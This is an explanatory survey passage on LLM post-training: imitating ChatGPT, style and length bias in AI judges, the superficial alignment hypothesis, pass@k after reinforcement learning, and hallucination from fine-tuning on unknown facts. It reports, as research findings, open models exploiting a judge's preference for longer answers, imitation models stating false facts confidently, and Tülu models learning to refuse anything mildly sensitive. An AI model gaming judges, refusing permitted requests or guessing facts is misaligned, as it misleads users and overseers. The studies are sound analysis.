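The imitation models had learned to write like ChatGPT. To measure this, Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also generated a second set of answers from ChatGPT to see how closely it matched the first.

| Measure of style | LLaMA 13B | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answers |
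|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, the imitation model used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT did, and it had picked up the authoritative tone within the first 20 million tokens. When asked how actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE, both models gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model wrongly said that REINFORCE, which has no critic, uses a separate one for each action. A reader who doesn't know the subject has no way to tell which list is right.

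Copying ChatGPT's style did make the imitation models much less toxic than their base models. ChatGPT's answers included refusals of questionable requests, and the imitation models learned to refuse in the same way.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how judges weigh accuracy against style. They used GPT-4 to write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions. Crowdworkers, two AI models and 20 experts with master's degrees then compared the answers. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings.

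| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short answers with none. The errors were obvious; one answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Based on the ratings, the correct answer would beat a badly wrong one of equal length about 59% of the time with the crowdworkers, 83% with the experts and 97% with GPT-4. But GPT-4 also rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one.

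The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain. Preferring longer answers is also not always a mistake, since an extra 50 words may contain useful detail, and the AI judges' instructions included level of detail as a criterion. Even so, the crowdworkers' weak response to major errors fits the result of the ChatGPT comparison.

### Correcting chat evaluations for length and style

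Judges' preference for longer answers became a practical problem once developers began to compete on automatic leaderboards. AlpacaEval, one of the most popular, gives a model 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

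Their correction estimates how much of each win comes from length. It fits the judge's past decisions with the formula

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big((\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second depends on the difference in length between their answers, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. Because $\tanh$ levels off, going from a long answer to a very long one adds little. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$. To get the corrected win rate, the software sets the length term to zero and recalculates. If the strength term is −0.5, the length term is 0.8 and the last term is zero, the raw win rate is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%, and the corrected one is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%.

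After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions about detail. Closed models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose in the ranking, and one early version of GPT-4 gained 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, which suggests that their training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Training on preferences, like imitation, can therefore inflate a model's win rate by making its answers longer.

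Length-controlled win rates don't fully correct for the length of answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to aim for changed.

Human votes need a similar adjustment. On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry model that turns these votes into scores: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. It measured each difference between the two answers relative to their total, so 20 extra tokens are a large difference between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but a tiny one between answers of 500 and 520.

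Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emoji and emotional tone. Li and colleagues warned that such adjustments can overcorrect, because length and quality may be correlated. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

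Dubois and colleagues reported that their correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected benchmark therefore predicts users' votes well, but style also affects those votes. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures, which casts doubt on win rates as evidence for both imitation and new methods of preference training.

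### What the ChatGPT study leaves open

Gudibande and colleagues did not train any models with RLHF, so their study did not test how RLHF would have affected LLaMA. They blamed the gap on LLaMA's weakness as a base model.

Their evidence for that explanation is good but indirect. They used a base model's size as a stand-in for its quality and tested no model above 13 billion parameters. They also had no access to ChatGPT's base model, so they could not measure how much of ChatGPT's lead came from pre-training. OpenAI's earlier results make RLHF an unlikely source of the lead in factual recall, since InstructGPT scored lower than plain GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests.

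The study also lists several possible confounders. ChatGPT may have been trained on some of the benchmark questions, which would have inflated its scores. The researchers trained only on ChatGPT's answers, though they could also have used it as a judge in preference training. They also collected their data in simple ways, without looking for the examples that would help the weaker model learn most.

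Gudibande and colleagues were less critical of imitation than their title suggests. They thought it worked well for a developer who already had a strong base model and wanted to avoid paying for human examples. They wrote that if two companies had equally good base models, one could easily copy the behavior of the other's assistant. They also shared the view that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

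### Broader data and stronger base models

A month later, a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington got better results from much the same material. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models on 12 public datasets, separately and in combination. Tülu is their name for the models trained on the broadest mixture.

| Model and training data | Knowledge (MMLU) | Math (GSM) | Coding (Codex-Eval) | Questions in 11 languages (TyDiQA) |
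|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, no further training | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | 43.2 |
| LLaMA 13B, ShareGPT conversations | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA 13B, human-written datasets | 50.2 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA 13B, human- and GPT-written datasets (Tülu) | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 45.6 |
| ChatGPT | 67.9 | 76.0 | 88.4 | 51.9 |

ShareGPT conversations improved three of these four scores, which conflicts with the finding that broad imitation brought no improvement on benchmarks. Differences in testing may explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues gave MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, which puts a base model at a disadvantage because it has not learned to follow instructions. Gudibande and colleagues included five examples. A lack of examples can't explain the gain in math, because the prompts for that test contained eight worked solutions.

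Imitating ShareGPT still closed only 27% of the gap to ChatGPT in knowledge, 20% in math and 9% in coding, and it made the multilingual score much worse. Wang and colleagues replied directly to the ChatGPT study, arguing that imitation data could bring significant improvements if it covered a wide enough range of skills. They agreed that existing datasets did not produce models close to the strongest closed ones. Their largest Tülu model, with 65 billion parameters, averaged 56.7 across six tests, compared with 72.3 for ChatGPT.

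They also produced clearer evidence that the base model matters. With the same training mixture, Pythia 6.9B averaged 26.2, LLaMA 7B 38.3 and LLaMA 2 7B 45.7. The two LLaMA models are the same size, but Meta pre-trained the newer one on twice as much text. That was enough for it to match the older 13-billion-parameter model, which averaged 45.2.

GPT-4's judgments again differed from the benchmark results. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT alone won 70.5% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while the 65-billion-parameter Tülu won only 61.8%, despite doing much better on the benchmarks. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's preferences can hide differences in ability, though they did not think the token count alone explained those preferences.

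Copying could exaggerate the teacher's behavior. On prompts designed to draw out hateful text, ChatGPT produced toxic answers 27.7% of the time and the 13-billion-parameter Tülu only 0.1%. Wang and colleagues suspected that their models had learned to refuse anything mildly sensitive.

Better ways of choosing examples have helped somewhat. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) presents Lion, a student model that learned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, over several rounds and about 450,000 requests. Lion improved on earlier imitation models but still trailed ChatGPT on difficult reasoning.

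### Imitation experiments in 2026

Recent experiments with far stronger students and teachers have reproduced a 2023 finding that learning from a better model can make the student worse at other things. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, isolated the effect of who writes the training text. They tried to teach a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a trait such as concern for animal welfare. GPT-4.1 wrote a set of answers, and then either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrote them to bring out the reasoning behind the trait.

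The teacher's rewrites instilled the trait more strongly than the student's own, but they also caused a larger drop in the student's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Rewrites by a stronger teacher, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, lowered the score as well. Rewrites by a larger model from the student's own Qwen family did about as little damage as the student's. De la Fuente and Conmy concluded that the damage depends on how close the text is to what the student would write, not on how capable the writer is.

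The damage was largely avoidable. In a second experiment, they trained the larger Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude Opus and mixed in Qwen's own answers to ordinary instructions. This recovered most of the lost GPQA score and kept the new behavior. Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not restore the score, so the benefit came from using Qwen's own answers and not just from extra variety. Gudibande and colleagues had left open whether a mixture like this could prevent the losses they saw. These tests involve narrow changes in behavior, so it is less certain that the same remedy would work for copying a whole assistant.

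Training that concentrates on one task can cause large losses in a model's other abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved performance on the target task but lowered scores for general abilities, such as following instructions, by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

Imitation can now bring a student almost level with its teacher on the target task. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes training a model to make better use of new information in its prompt, a skill measured by the CL-bench benchmark. Each student learned from one teacher's answers to synthetic tasks, which the developers built from altered public documents. The best student rose from 13.7 to 22.8, just below the 23.9 of its teacher, Qwen3.8-2.4T. The strongest teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student,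 at 19.7.

This result is much better than what broad imitation achieved in 2023, and it fits the earlier finding that copying works best on a well-defined task. The choice of teacher mattered more on a related test that differed more from the training tasks. After further reinforcement learning, the student that started from Qwen's answers scored 13.8 on this test, and one that started from a weaker teacher's answers scored 9.1.

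*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, states the usual limit of imitation, which is that a model can at best match its demonstrator. The best CL-bench student passed its teacher only after the reinforcement learning stage, which raised its score from 22.8 to 24.6. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage raised the same base model's score only from 13.7 to 16.9, probably because the model seldom wrote answers good enough to earn an informative reward.

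## Does post-training add abilities or bring out those of the base model?

Post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, though it can also add new ones. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training, and a thousand good examples can teach it to respond like an assistant. Its skill at mathematics, however, keeps improving with far more post-training than that. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning ability or only makes the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve on rare occasions.

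### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. On this view, a base model can already write many kinds of text, and post-training only steers it towards the kind a helpful assistant would write.

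If the base model already has the abilities, post-training has little to teach, so a small set of examples should be enough. Any competent method should then work, and the choice between RLHF and imitation should affect quality much less than the base model does.

Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction about small datasets by training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, using SFT alone. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 more in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowdworkers compared the new model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a same-sized version of Alpaca trained on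 52 times as many examples.

In tests on a smaller LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as much data from the same source did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

These results show how much a small dataset can achieve, but they are weaker evidence about RLHF. The percentages include ties, so people still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models, so LIMA's win doesn't show that 1,000 examples work as well as RLHF. The crowdworkers also judged by preference, which often rewards style over accuracy.

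### Prompting instead of training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted a base model without changing its weights. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all, before the user's question. The sample answers mimic ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a list and a short summary. OpenAI's models graded the answers to 1,000 test instructions, giving scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

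| Base model | With URIAL | After the developer's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

Lin and colleagues also examined which tokens post-training changes. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat write answers, then gave the base model the same text up to each position and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens it ranked lower were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" or the start of a disclaimer. Facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

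The agreement between the base and chat models is weaker evidence than it looks, because at every position the base model was continuing the chat model's text. A model that rarely begins a good answer may be able to continue one. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive tasks might still require training.

### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Scores on some exams changed by more than ten points, in both directions. For example, the microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while the chemistry score rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. Chance probably explains some of these changes, as the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions.

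The prompts included worked examples, which showed the base model what to do. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers, where the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) suggests that this advantage can be large. On open-ended questions about language, human graders gave DeepSeek V3's base model 2.7% of the possible points and Ministral 3 14B's 2.5%, far below the post-trained versions. The base models answered every question but rarely supplied the requested analysis. Differences in prompts and length limits may have widened the gap.

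GPT-4's exam results are good evidence that post-training barely changed what the model knew, but they are a poor measure of what it could do for a user. They also reflect the combined effect of all post-training, so we can't use them to separate the effects of RLHF and SFT.

### Where a few examples fall short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

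| Model | First answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with URIAL | 7.61 | 6.61 |
| Llama 2 70B, post-trained | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 base model with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4, post-trained | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Llama 2 70B was one of two models that scored higher on the first answer when prompted with URIAL than after post-training. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the score with URIAL barely rose, while the post-trained version's score rose by 1.6 points. Prompting evidently failed to bring out much of the improvement that Meta's newer post-training produced.

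The low follow-up scores are easier to explain, since URIAL's samples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the post-trained version's 7.73. LIMA had the same weakness, and adding only 30 sample dialogues cut its failures from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46, which fits the hypothesis well.

Reasoning is harder to reconcile with it. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of a task. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

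$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ is 5, ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The models learned the required format from about 100 examples, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

They also trained one version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new math problems, and the math version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it chose the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the math version's 0.24% of the time.

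The rising scores show that a few examples are not always enough, but training could have raised them either by creating the ability or by helping the model use an existing one more consistently.

### Success in one attempt and in many

Researchers can give a model many attempts at each problem to look for abilities it seldom shows. Pass@1 is the model's average success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

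Suppose a test has two problems:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve problem B, which the base model sometimes solved.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so their results don't directly concern human feedback. On mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter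 base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent and loses some of the rarer ones. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, likewise found that after RLVR, models lost verified solutions to more questions than they gained.

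The reward helps explain this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that an algorithm of this kind cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, because there is no success to reinforce.

Imitation did not have this limit. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed clearly ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each had. In this case, imitation added abilities, while reinforcement learning brought out ones the base model already had.

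### Replies to the pass@k result

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They used another AI model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

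Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it solved and found valid reasoning for 24. They saw the same pattern in coding, where a program must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

A controlled experiment suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small models entirely on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on longer ones, even though an answer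 counted only if every reasoning step was correct. These models had only 100 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of a small chat model, so the exact thresholds may not carry over.

Two other studies support the idea that reinforcement learning can combine skills, but only if the model starts with the right ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles and use unfamiliar arrangements of operations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

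Studies from 2026 are also divided. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. But in one experiment, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper interprets as a sign of modest new reasoning ability. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on unfinished base models improved both pass@1 and pass@32, though 32 attempts may be too few for a base model to catch up.

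In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined which tokens reinforcement learning changes. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on a high-school mathematics competition from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, produced 35% of the gain.

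The base model therefore had most of what it needed to solve these problems. The result also undermines the argument that training which changes few tokens must be superficial, since changing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the model's accuracy. Over 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, because it kept more of the base model's variety.

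Most experiments in this dispute used models with at most 32 billion parameters and much less reinforcement learning than leading developers can run, so they don't establish a limit on what larger models or longer training could achieve.

### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "ability". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model:

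$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the model's weights. The program $P$ can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. According to the hypothesis, access to a pre-trained model reduces the program needed for many tasks from very long to short.

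No one can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, but any working program gives an upper limit. For some tasks, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached strong scores with programs as small as 151 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision. Pre-training made strong scores on mathematics, translation and instruction following possible, but the best scores could require programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, the programs needed to reach the same scores could be thousands of times shorter.

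This version holds up, as does the narrower claim that a model can learn an assistant's tone and format from very few examples. The claim that post-training teaches only style is wrong, because reasoning improves so much with more data. There is also no good evidence for a general rule that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model, although it often fails to do so on problems like those in pre-training.

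The choice of post-training method matters even if post-training only brings out abilities the base model already has. A user who asks a question once gets little from a model that answers it correctly in one attempt out of fifty. A method that raises that rate to nine in ten makes the model much better, whether or not it adds an ability.

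## Why might learning from feedback beat copying?

The best-supported explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so the same data can teach a model more about what a good answer is than about how to write one. Copying can also train a model to guess at facts it hasn't learned, and it gives the model no feedback on its own mistakes. Models trained with reinforcement learning have usually done better on unfamiliar problems than those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, but better SFT data removes much of the difference.

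### Compounding error

During SFT, a model predicts each token of an example answer from the earlier tokens of that same answer. When the model is in use, it has written those earlier tokens itself. If it writes something the teacher who supplied the examples never would, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training examples, which makes further mistakes more likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves in positions a beginner rarely reaches.

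The case against copying depends on the claim that one mistake leads to more, not just that mistakes add up over a long answer. Even if mistakes are independent, a model that gets 1% of tokens wrong has a $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, chance of writing 500 tokens without an error. But that calculation applies to any model, however developers trained it, and a token that differs from the teacher's is often not a mistake.

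Ross and Bagnell analyzed the worst case in 2010, for imitation learning in general. Suppose a copier departs from its teacher with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and after the first departure gets every remaining step wrong. Over $H$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly

$$\varepsilon\,\big(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

Suppose a model departs from the behavior it was trained to imitate once per 10,000 tokens on average, and every token after a departure is also wrong. A 500-token answer would then contain an average of 12.5 wrong tokens, compared with 0.05 if each mistake stayed isolated. Doubling the answer's length would roughly quadruple the number of wrong tokens. Ross and Bagnell showed that this quadratic growth can occur even in a task with only three possible states.

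Interactive methods can avoid it. The learner acts, and the teacher shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The expected loss is then at most about $\mu \varepsilon H$, where $\mu$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. If a mistake affects only one step, the loss in the example is back to 0.05. If a single mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, $\mu$ is as large as $H$ and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

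Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that the quadratic penalty comes partly from how the older analysis measured error. It counted wrong actions, whereas SFT minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. For that loss, they proved that the copier's expected shortfall in reward is at most on the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

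where $R$ is the largest total reward an answer can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could choose between, and $n$ is the number of example answers. The length of the answer doesn't appear. If a whole answer earns at most one point, longer answers carry no penalty. If each token can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the penalty grows in proportion to length, as it does for the interactive methods. The improvement is possible because this loss limits the chance that the copier departs from the teacher anywhere in the answer, and not just its error rate at a typical step.

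This version of the result assumes that the teacher always gives the same response to the same input, and that the student uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the teacher's answers vary, quadratic growth can return unless the student can recover from mistakes with little loss. The student must also be able to match the teacher exactly, which a 7-billion-parameter model probably can't do when copying a far larger one.

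In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that models trained by copying did no worse as the task became longer. Their results for text generation were similar, though less clear-cut. They still think that copying is probably unstable in some practical settings, and that the assumptions in current theory are too coarse to explain when.

Compounding error may not explain much of the benefit of RLHF, however. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that interaction normally helps because the learner practices recovering from its mistakes, whereas a language model can only add tokens. It can write a correction but can't remove the wrong text. RLHF also beat SFT even on short summaries, which leave little room for errors to multiply. Compounding error is a more plausible problem for long chains of reasoning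 or tasks with many steps.

### Training a model to guess

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman of OpenAI argued that copying answers can teach a model to make things up. Goldberg explained the argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). The argument applies to questions a model must answer from memory, not to tasks such as summarizing a text in the prompt.

Suppose a training example asks who founded an obscure company and gives the correct name. If the base model already knows the name, SFT teaches it to answer from its knowledge, which is what developers want. If it doesn't know, training still pushes it to produce the name. The model may memorize this one answer, which is harmless but not very useful. If it generalizes, it learns to answer such questions with a plausible name whether or not it knows the right one. Goldberg argued that the people who write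 the examples can't avoid this because they don't know which facts the model knows.

Reinforcement learning discourages guessing, because made-up answers are usually wrong and lower the model's average score. Developers can also choose rewards that favor admitting ignorance. If a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 2, guessing raises the average score only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

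Feedback can teach a model to say "I don't know" only if the scorer notices wrong answers, and Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often didn't check answers. The model must also sometimes say "I don't know" before training can reward it. Goldberg suggested teaching it to do this with some supervised fine-tuning first, but warned that it might then say it too often.

Imitation data makes the problem worse because the student model and the teacher model have learned different facts. The student learns to state facts only the teacher has learned, and may learn to decline questions it could have answered. This would help explain why Koala, trained on ChatGPT's answers, made false statements so confidently.

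Readers raised two good objections in comments on Goldberg's essay. One pointed out that OpenAI's SFT models invented facts less often than its RLHF models in the InstructGPT experiment. However, that measure covered tasks in which the answer should come from the prompt, so it doesn't test Goldberg's claim about answers from memory. Another reader asked why training on an unknown fact wouldn't add it to the model's knowledge, as pre-training does.

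Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with short factual questions. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. By this test, 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown. They then trained copies of the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

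The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did little harm. But after 50 passes it had memorized everything, and the more unknown facts the training set contained, the worse it did on new questions. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on only one kind of fact.

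| Facts in the training set | All new questions, at best stopping point | All new questions, after 50 passes | New questions the base model reliably answered, at best stopping point | The same questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Inconsistently recalled | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

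After memorizing unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions that the base model had always got right, none of which had appeared in training. The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning unfamiliar locations could make a model worse at naming a company's founder. This is what one would expect if the model had developed a general tendency to answer without relying on the facts it learned in pretraining.

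Gekhman and colleagues summarized the effect with a simple formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6. If it goes on to learn the other half, its score should fall to 36.4.

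The experiment supports Schulman's account of the harm but not the conclusion that avoiding it requires reinforcement learning. Stopping training early prevented most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried changing the answers to all the unknown training questions to "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained this way answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43% right. The change therefore reduced correct answers from 43% to 36% of all test questions, but it reduced wrong answers from 57% to 22%.

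Stopping early requires only a set of held-out questions, but removing or relabeling the unknown facts requires an estimate of which facts the model has already learned. Sampling many answers to each question can provide that estimate, but sampling 170 per question takes a lot of computation. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took a similar precaution with Llama 3 by keeping its instruction data in line with what the model had learned in pre-training. Their own experiment covered one model and short answers, with no reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much better feedback would have done.

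*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two related studies. In one, Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data. That would explain why the model guesses after training on unknown facts and why relabeling them "I don't know" helps. The other study found that after a model learns new facts, it assigns higher probability to the names in those facts, even in unrelated contexts.

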